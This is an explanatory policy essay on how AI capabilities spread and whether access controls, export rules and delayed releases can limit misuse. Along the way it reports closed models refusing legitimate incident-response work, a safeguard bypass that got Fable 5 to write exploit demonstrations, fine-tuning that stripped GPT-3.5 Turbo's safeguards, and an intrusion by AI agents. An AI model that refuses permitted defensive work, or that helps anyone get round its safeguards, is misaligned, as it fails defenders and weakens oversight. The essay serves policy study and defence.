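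The American political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such cases with adoption-capacity theory, which he set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much an organisation has to change to use it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) describes how to judge both. The cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Organisational change is hardest when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the status of its leading people, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

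| Innovation | Money | Organisational change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most countries preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Many capable states relied on an alliance with the United States instead |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

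The low rating for nuclear weapons makes sense for using them, since even a crude bomb gives its owner enormous power without any reform of the army. It makes less sense for building them, since Hymans found that many nuclear programmes failed because of bad management.

Organisational flexibility is also hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups to measure it, assuming that older groups find it harder to change. Critics in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF argue that size would be a better measure. Until scholars settle such questions, the theory is more useful for explaining past cases than for predicting who will adopt AI.

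A finished AI model lowers both the financial and the organisational barriers. Its developer has already paid for the training, and the model can write the code that connects it to other software and teach people how to use it. A group of five hackers also has no senior officers whose careers depend on the old methods. Such a group needs little money and little organisational change to adopt AI-assisted hacking, so the theory predicts that the practice will spread quickly.

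A model can draft new procedures for an army, but it cannot make commanders trust its choice of targets or settle who is responsible when it is wrong. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's many civilian uses to limit the first adopter's advantage, but thinks effective military use could still require organisational change. If the most important military applications need purely military research, they will also be harder to copy.

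### Why stolen designs are not enough

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that it has become much harder for rising states to catch up by copying the leaders' weapons. Many scholars have assumed that states can do this cheaply. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, the most advanced of its day. A century later, China was struggling to match American fighter jets, even though it had far better communications than Germany had and could use cyber-espionage.

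Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become harder to copy because they have grown more complex. An F-35 fighter has more than 300,000 parts, according to Horowitz. In War on the Rocks, the Gillis write that extremely small imperfections can make a whole system fail or leave an aircraft exposed to enemy countermeasures. Someone with stolen drawings therefore still needs years of testing and refinement. China has put many more stealth fighters into service since 2019, so complexity seems to delay copying for a long time rather than prevent it permanently.

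The argument that complexity makes a technology hard to copy fails for a model's weights. A large model may be harder to understand than a fighter jet, but a thief can copy it exactly without understanding it. Training methods are harder to copy than weights but easier than a jet. Rivals have to test and adjust what they learn, but they matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months.

Complexity becomes a barrier again once a model controls a weapon. A drone's camera, engine, radio and software have to work together while an enemy tries to jam or deceive them. AI agents could speed up programming and simulations, but flight tests still need aircraft, a test range and time.

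The need for reliability depends on the use. Pilots need their aircraft to work every time. A criminal who sends automated attacks to a thousand companies can profit if one of them succeeds, because the failed attacks lose very little money.

### Spreading a technology through a country

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's power depends less on inventing a technology than on using it widely. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and AI have potential users in nearly every part of the economy. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding says such technologies have a significant impact only when they reach those users.

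Ding bases this on the history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In the late nineteenth century, for instance, Germany led in much of science, but Ding attributes America's rise to the engineers who spread machine tools through its factories. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to benefit from AI because it is better able to spread people with the right skills across its economy.

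This account only partly applies to finished software. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the full benefit of electric motors, but a company can start using a model in a day. The model can also do some of the work of the engineers Ding considers so important. But a hospital or a ministry still has to put its records in order, decide which data the model may access and change people's jobs, so the benefits are likely to arrive well after the software.

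The theory is also limited to long-term economic growth, and Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that it had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A richer economy can pay for a stronger army over several decades, but a group that wants to rob a cryptocurrency exchange needs only its own members to use the model well.

### What a model does not supply

To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs a dangerous organism or the materials to make one, suitable equipment, and somewhere to work without attracting attention. They then have to grow the organism, keep it alive and release it in a form that infects people. A model could have warned Aum Shinrikyo that its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain, but the group would still have had to obtain a dangerous strain and produce it without ruining it. Each failed attempt also uses up materials and may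 injure the people involved or expose what they are doing.

An attacker could pay a commercial laboratory to do some of the work, but its staff might ask what the order was for. Automating more laboratory work could reduce the need for skilled workers, as machines did for copying DNA, but an attacker would still have to own or hire an automated laboratory.

Militaries need data that commercial models mostly lack. Horowitz points out that finding objects in drone video, the purpose of the Pentagon's Project Maven, is much the same task for an algorithm as tagging holiday photographs. The algorithm therefore transfers easily from civilian to military use, but it has to be trained on images such as pictures of camouflaged vehicles taken by military sensors, and armed forces hold most of these.

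An army also needs satellites or drones to collect current information, communications that survive jamming, and vehicles and weapons to act on what the model finds. It has to test all of these together against people trying to fool the system. Horowitz quotes the engineer Missy Cummings, who found that nearly all the agencies developing autonomous ground and underwater vehicles were struggling to get them from development into operation. That was in 2018, and models have improved greatly since then, but armies still need to test them in the field.

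**Enough chips.** One copy of a model can do only so much work. At $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's Zero Energy network, attacking 300 such networks would cost about $50,000, which a criminal gang could afford. Keeping 10,000 agents at work all year, at the same rate of about $11 an hour, would cost

*10,000 × 8,760 hours × $10.91 ≈ $960 million*

A large intelligence service could manage that if it could get the chips. Export controls can therefore limit how widely a state uses a model, even when they cannot stop the state from having a copy.

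### The attacks of autumn 2026

Hacking is the best test of these arguments, because attackers have been using AI on a large scale and need very little besides a computer. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which Britain's NCSC published on 24 November, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to search a network for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The frameworks were meant for security testers, but attackers combine them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

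The framework getting the most attention is Artex. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Artex was apparently behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and that the FBI says both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The security company Infrawatch has found frameworks of this kind on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of those machines presumably belong to legitimate testers.

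The NCSC found that the attackers got in through leaked or default passwords, badly configured systems and similar mistakes, not through any new kind of weakness. Standard precautions would have prevented nearly all of it. The frameworks still helped the attackers, because software agents search exhaustively, learn from each failure immediately and cost little to run. An error that might have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. This matches the NCSC's 2025 prediction that AI would increase the number of attacks on systems with known flaws.

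The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies, most of which help organisations respond to attacks. Many said attacks rose by 30% to 100% in October, compared with a year earlier or with the rest of 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia reported three times as many attacks as in October 2025. But Sophos and Huntress saw no increase over the year, and Rapid7, whose total rose by 41%, said the number of severe incidents hadn't changed.

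These companies profit from concern about hacking, and their totals include attacks that did not involve AI. But companies in several countries recorded the rise just as the frameworks were spreading, so AI is the most likely cause of much of it. Rapid7's figures suggest that the extra attacks were mostly minor, as one would expect if attackers had gained more speed than skill.

A shortage of human labour still seems to limit some criminals. Sygnia's chief executive, Guy Segal, described an American company that agreed to pay a ransom. The gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This is a single anecdote, and the gang could presumably use AI for the negotiations too.

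AI is harder for defenders to adopt than for attackers. An attacker can download a framework and start, while a company with thousands of machines has to find out what it owns, fix it and keep its services running. David Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The NCSC's finding that the attacks were not novel may give a false sense of security. Investigators can study only the attacks that somebody notices, and the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but quieter ones could follow. AI can also find new flaws. In October researchers used it to find two serious ones in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, and some European governments took their sites offline. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* reports that the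 flaws could in theory have let an intruder control a web server without a password.

### How states are using AI

States have also built on open models and ready-made tools. The NCSC has observed Russian cyber actors retraining open models for their intelligence needs instead of building their own, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. This saves Russia most of the development cost, but retraining still takes suitable data and people who know what the intelligence services want.

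Hindustan Times' *Google, CrowdStrike and Kroll struggle to handle surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that, from mid-October, a group broke into several government agencies and companies and targeted hundreds of other organisations. The American company CrowdStrike says the group, which allegedly works for Chinese intelligence, uses an AI tool released earlier in 2026 for website developers to find weaknesses in their own software. Intelligence agencies already have targets, trained staff and a use for stolen information, so a better tool helps them immediately.

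In March 2025, NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational command. The software combines information from many sources to help staff follow events, plan operations and choose targets. NATO said it bought the system only six months after setting out its requirements, which is very quick for a military purchase.

The work behind the system took much longer than buying it. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017, and NATO's members had spent decades building the satellites, aircraft and headquarters that supply the information and act on it. A country without these could buy similar software and gain much less. The purchase is also little evidence of how well NATO would use the system in a war.

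### Who still needs more than a model

The remaining requirements matter least for criminals who attack ordinary companies. They can reach their targets online, their mistakes do them little harm, and the model can do most of the technical work. Fraud is similar, although a fraudster still has to collect the money without getting caught.

Specialist skills and inside knowledge matter more when hackers want to cause physical damage. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that if attackers and defenders have comparable AI tools, the advantage will shift to areas where people still add something, including niche skills, insiders and operations that affect physical equipment. Someone who wants to shut down a power station may need to know how that particular plant works, which isn't always written down where a model could read it. An intelligence service can recruit an employee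 or study the same equipment, but a small gang usually can't.

The trials with mid-2025 models suggest that getting materials and doing the laboratory work are probably still the largest obstacles for a lone person or small group that wants a biological weapon. A state with a biological laboratory already has most of what they lack, so a good model could help it much sooner.

What armed forces need besides a model depends on the task. A great power can use AI for intelligence analysis, planning and hacking with the data and staff it already has, and its main difficulty is getting a large organisation to change. A middle power may also lack sensors and chips, but it can buy complete systems from an ally or a company. Autonomous weapons demand the most from both, because they require a tested vehicle and a factory to build thousands of them, as well as a model.

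## What can limits on access still achieve?

Governments can try to control who uses a model, even though they cannot ration good management or years of experience. Chip controls do this indirectly, by limiting who can train and run large models. In 2026 governments also began to target finished models. The United States cut foreigners off from two of them for almost three weeks, and China drafted rules on sending its best models abroad.

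### The American control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, best known for its limits on chip sales, also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, as GAO describes. According to National Law Review, the requirement covered closed models, and officials would normally refuse licences for exports outside a short list of allied countries. It applied even to weights that a foreign company trained abroad on American chips.

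The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but it left the text in place. The control on weights was still in the regulations in July 2026, and National Law Review warned that officials could revive it without notice. They can no longer do so, because the November 2026 rule on rented chips formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

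The Commerce Department set a much narrower condition in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales to China. Cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked most hacking work, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to selected organisations for defensive security.

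Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government was alarmed because Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public, could write the same demonstration.

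Anthropic had an obvious reason to play the problem down. But if its tests were sound, foreigners could get everything in the report from a free download despite the order. Officials may have feared that the same trick would reveal much more of the model's ability, but Anthropic says it did not.

The government reversed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that this group included about 100 organisations. On 30 June the government withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses ordinary debugging requests more often. At that point Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American organisations, although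 export law no longer required this.

The legal basis for the order was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely does not count as an export. The order also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied to every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Congress has considered a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests many legislators think it lacks that power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises the same doubt about the November rule on rented chips.

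An order like this works only on a closed model. It also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that Washington can't turn off. At a G7 lunch that month, President Macron of France warned that the power to turn models off would damage the American AI companies.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls in October. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including large models, chip designs, computing clusters, and agents for defence and critical infrastructure. The reported thresholds for models are 10^26 FLOP of training compute, two trillion weights, and a place among the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards.

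Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion weights, which puts it over the second threshold. But the draft reportedly exempts weights that are already public, so it would affect only Moonshot's later models. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. The commerce ministry promised to clear open-source technology as soon as a company files its application.

If the ministry keeps that promise, Chinese developers can go on publishing much as before, but Beijing would gain a way to stop a release. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies, and says it is unclear how the quick approval would work. The public consultation ran until 15 November, and the details depend on the final rules.

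A strict version would slow the spread of AI more than any recent American measure, because the strongest open models come from China. But like the old limits on fast computers, the fixed thresholds for compute and weights would become less effective as technology improved. The leaderboard test would keep up with the frontier, but it would presumably stop covering a model once ten better ones existed.

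### Restricted releases by developers

Developers have also limited access themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. In June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and in September it released GPT-6 Astra first to trusted security organisations.

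For models on general sale, developers depend on safeguards. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. It sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the limit usually gets help only with routine security work. Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully resistant to bypasses, so it also watches for patterns of misuse.

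After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating bypasses. It rates a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. A government that applied the first criterion to Amazon's report would have had to check what free models could already do.

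Under these arrangements, the developer or the government chooses who counts as a trusted defender. Large companies and operators of critical infrastructure get access easily, but the volunteers who maintain much of the world's shared software and the small hospitals that run it mostly do not.

### Keeping dangerous AI from malicious actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to go much further. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that terrorists and small pariah states will use AI to make biological weapons or attack power grids, and they propose three ways to prevent it:

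- **Chip security.** Governments keep track of where advanced chips are, monitor shipments, and use features in the chips that report their location.
- **Weight security.** Developers protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft and leaks, including by their own staff.
- **Safeguards.** AI companies detect and refuse malicious requests, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for the sequences of known pathogens.

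Each measure has a precedent in the control of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The proposal doesn't require rival powers to trust each other completely, because neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have such weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues treat competition between the great powers as a separate problem and propose deterrence to deal with it.

The three measures depend heavily on one another. Safeguards on a company's service don't apply to a stolen copy of its model, and even perfect protection against theft doesn't help if another company publishes an equally good model. Tracking chips cannot stop people from running the published model, because a single server may be enough. To keep a capability from terrorists, governments would therefore have to persuade every developer that has it, including Chinese developers, to keep its weights private.

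### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which works better for training a model than for containing a finished one.

The comparison also leaves out defenders. Nobody needs plutonium to protect a city from a nuclear bomb, so keeping plutonium scarce doesn't make the city harder to defend. But a hospital may need a strong model to find the flaws in its own network before a criminal does, so controls on AI take something useful from defenders as well as attackers.

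The nuclear treaty also offered countries help with civilian nuclear power in return for giving up the bomb. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restrictions on AI offer poorer countries no such deal. Gomes cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, of which 30 offer the graphics chips that AI needs. Countries without them can still download a small model and adapt it to their own language and institutions. If they lose that option, they have to send their data to foreign companies or look for unofficial sources that nobody supervises.

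Gomes still wants an international body that would do for AI roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear technology. The idea is to make open models safer with security features in the chips that run them, for example by having the chips prove what software they are running. This wouldn't help with the millions of chips already in use, which don't have those features.

### Using the delay to prepare

Toner accepts most of the argument for non-proliferation, namely that AI may soon make terrible attacks easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But Toner disagrees about the remedy, because a given capability keeps getting cheaper, and controls meant to contain it permanently would become more invasive every year and still work less well.

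Toner therefore proposes treating the time before a capability spreads as an adaptation buffer. During this period, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could train the operators of power grids and water systems, build the best models into widely used security software, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Against biological weapons, they could screen orders for DNA and other materials, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Toner, who is not an expert in either field, offers these only as examples.

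Developers can lengthen the buffer by releasing open models later, and Toner favours keeping the most advanced models private for a while. Researchers can lengthen it by predicting a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparations start before any model has it. Toner judged in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having it.

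Toner admits that the strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would immediately end the buffer. The owners of critical infrastructure might be too slow to change. If AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, society may not have time to prepare for all of them. The argument also covers only misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI system that escaped human control.

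In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many people who call for non-proliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two and stop China from stealing American models. Hendrycks and colleagues want something more permanent, and the objection that this would require ever more invasive controls is convincing.

### Acting before the model exists

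Barnett thinks both approaches start too late for the most dangerous models. Barnett's employer, MIRI, supports an international halt. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause enormous harm, help to build another model that could, or be modified to do either.

Because a finished model is hard to delete or contain, the regime Barnett describes concentrates on training. Governments would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let people build dangerous models below the limit. They would inspect one another to check compliance. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, although they deeply distrusted each other.

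Barnett asks governments to keep open the option of stopping AI development, not to stop it now. They could require new chips to report their location, limit chip sales to small buyers, who would rent computing time instead, and keep chip factories concentrated in a few places. Developers would report what their models can do, and inspectors might work permanently inside the companies. Barnett wants these measures soon because nobody will know exactly when it has become too late. Some losses of control can be reversed, such as a government's refusal to allow inspections, but nobody can take back a model or a better training method after it is published.

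The case for acting early is sound if such models are possible and governments might want to stop them. But it would be politically difficult, because governments would have to accept costs and inspections before anyone had built the models they were meant to prevent, and a country that refused could gain a large advantage. If software progress is anywhere near tenfold a year, the compute limit would also have to fall quickly unless the restrictions on research worked. Those restrictions may be the hardest part to enforce, because small groups can do much of the research on a few chips.

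### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights point out that the people who protect computer systems need good models too. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, for example, closed models refused to help. The company instead ran GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

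Commey (2026) cautions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that this is a single case and that nobody measured how often closed models refuse such work. The case also doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. A closed developer could approve emergency teams in advance, or a hospital network could keep a tested model on its own servers without publishing it. Hugging Face itself recommended keeping safeguards on commercial services and having a private model ready as a fallback.

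Publishing a model also helps fewer defenders than the word "open" implies. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3 properly. AMD needed only eight to load and test it, but a small hospital probably doesn't have even eight.

Gomes adds that withholding weights doesn't protect a model if the developer lets customers fine-tune it. Researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it through the company's own service for less than 20 cents. The company can at least detect such a customer and close the account.

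One argument for open weights is that withholding a model may mainly delay cautious people. A criminal can buy stolen access, and a state can steal the weights or distil the model. Both can also use a Chinese model without checking whether it is legal. A hospital or a power company would hesitate to do any of this. According to National Law Review, an American company whose business is subject to export rules may risk breaking them by using a Chinese model. If attackers get a substitute first, the restriction gives them a head start over the people it was meant to protect.

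### Commey's model of who waits

Commey turned this argument into a mathematical model. If a developer withholds its model, each group has to wait for something equally useful, whether by theft, distillation, a foreign release or its own research. Group *i* finds a substitute at a constant rate of *λᵢ* per year, so its average wait is 1/*λᵢ* years, and the chance that it still has nothing after *t* years is

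*e^(−λᵢt)*

Immediate release would give everyone the model at once, so it would make the most difference to the group most likely to still be waiting for access. The table uses Commey's example values and assumes the model is equally useful to everyone.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of still waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% |
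| Opportunistic attackers with no other source | No substitute | 100% |

With these numbers, release helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, as supporters of open weights say. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because they would otherwise get nothing. If defenders found substitutes faster than sophisticated attackers did, release would also help sophisticated attackers more than defenders.

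To judge which policy is best overall, Commey also assigned values to the harm from misuse, the benefits of wide access and the fact that nobody can recall published weights. The model compares four policies:

- The developer keeps control of access permanently.
- Selected defenders get the model first, and everyone else gets the weights later.
- The developer publishes the weights immediately, with safeguards that determined users can remove.
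- The developer publishes the weights with almost no safeguards.

With the example values, giving defenders a head start of 1.72 years was slightly better than immediate release with safeguards and much better than permanent control. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and release with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the range of values Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With a wider range, permanent control was best in 32.3% of cases, almost as often as immediate release with safeguards.

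The results depend on several strong assumptions. One is that a substitute is either good enough or useless, although a real one may be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them. Another is that each group finds its substitute independently of the others. This is unrealistic for the most common route, because when a company such as Moonshot publishes an AI model, attackers and defenders can download it on the same day. Anyone using the analysis must also supply a value for the damage a catastrophe would do.

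Nobody has measured the real waiting times, as Commey acknowledges, so the model can't show whether any particular developer should publish. It is still useful because anyone applying it has to state whom they expect a restriction to delay. It also explains why safeguards can be worth adding to open weights even though experts can remove them, since many opportunistic attackers won't bother or won't know how.

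### Six months to patch software

Suppose a developer gives its new model to selected defenders in January, and attackers get an equally good one in July. That gap is realistic, since open models trail closed ones in cybersecurity by about six months.

The model can start searching a program for flaws on the first day and suggest a repair for each one it finds. People then have to check the repairs, and every user of the program has to install them. Installation is often the slowest step. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry attack used that flaw to lock hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

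Two months was enough for everyone who acted, so six months is very useful for software that somebody maintains, but six months does little for an old medical device that its manufacturer no longer supports. Because AI can turn published fixes into attacks, defenders should also do most of their searching for flaws in private and prepare customers to install the fixes quickly.

Commey gives a formula for the chance that defenders finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

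*P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))*

Here *τ* is the length of the head start in years, *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, and *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. Suppose the head start is six months and attackers take 1.05 years on average, as in the table. If defenders need a month on average, their chance of installing protection in time is about 93%. If they need five months, it is about 60%, and if they need a year, it is 32%. Faster installation can therefore help as much as a longer delay. Commey suggests tying the public release to tested fixes and protected systems, not to a fixed date.

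In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found using AI and passes them to the organisations that need to fix them. It has not published the most important number, which is how quickly those organisations make the repairs.

### Six months to produce a vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19 in January 2020. Moderna gave its first volunteers an experimental vaccine in March, but Moderna and Pfizer did not begin their final large trials until more than six months after the genome came out. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine in December, nearly eleven months after publication, and most people waited well into 2021 for a dose. This was by far the fastest development of a vaccine for a new disease, and years of earlier research had made it possible.

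Six months would therefore not have been enough. Commey's formula is too optimistic here because it includes some chance that defenders finish very early, while a vaccine has to go through months of trials and manufacturing. AI could shorten the design stage, but that was already the quickest part.

If the attacker uses a new or altered virus, a delay before the attack may produce no vaccine at all, because scientists can't make a matching one until they know what the attacker has made. For a known disease such as smallpox, which already has a vaccine, governments could use a six-month delay to make and store more doses. For an unknown disease, they could use the time to stockpile masks and tighten the screening of DNA orders. New vaccine factories and drugs that work against many viruses would take years.

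For software, Toner is largely right that a temporary delay is worth having, provided defenders use it. The case for open weights is also strongest for software, because thousands of people maintain it and many could use a good model to repair it. The case is weaker for biological weapons, because wide access to a model does little to speed up trials or build factories, and a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

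Biology is therefore the best case for the strict controls that Hendrycks and colleagues want, but those controls would have to hold for years, while open models usually catch up in months. A developer can gain some of that time by leaving dangerous biological data out of training or by not publishing a model that fails its safety tests. Governments could gain more by stopping every developer from training such a model, as Barnett proposes, but they would need an international agreement that does not exist. Toner's biological preparations would also take years, so governments have to begin them long before anyone releases the model they fear.
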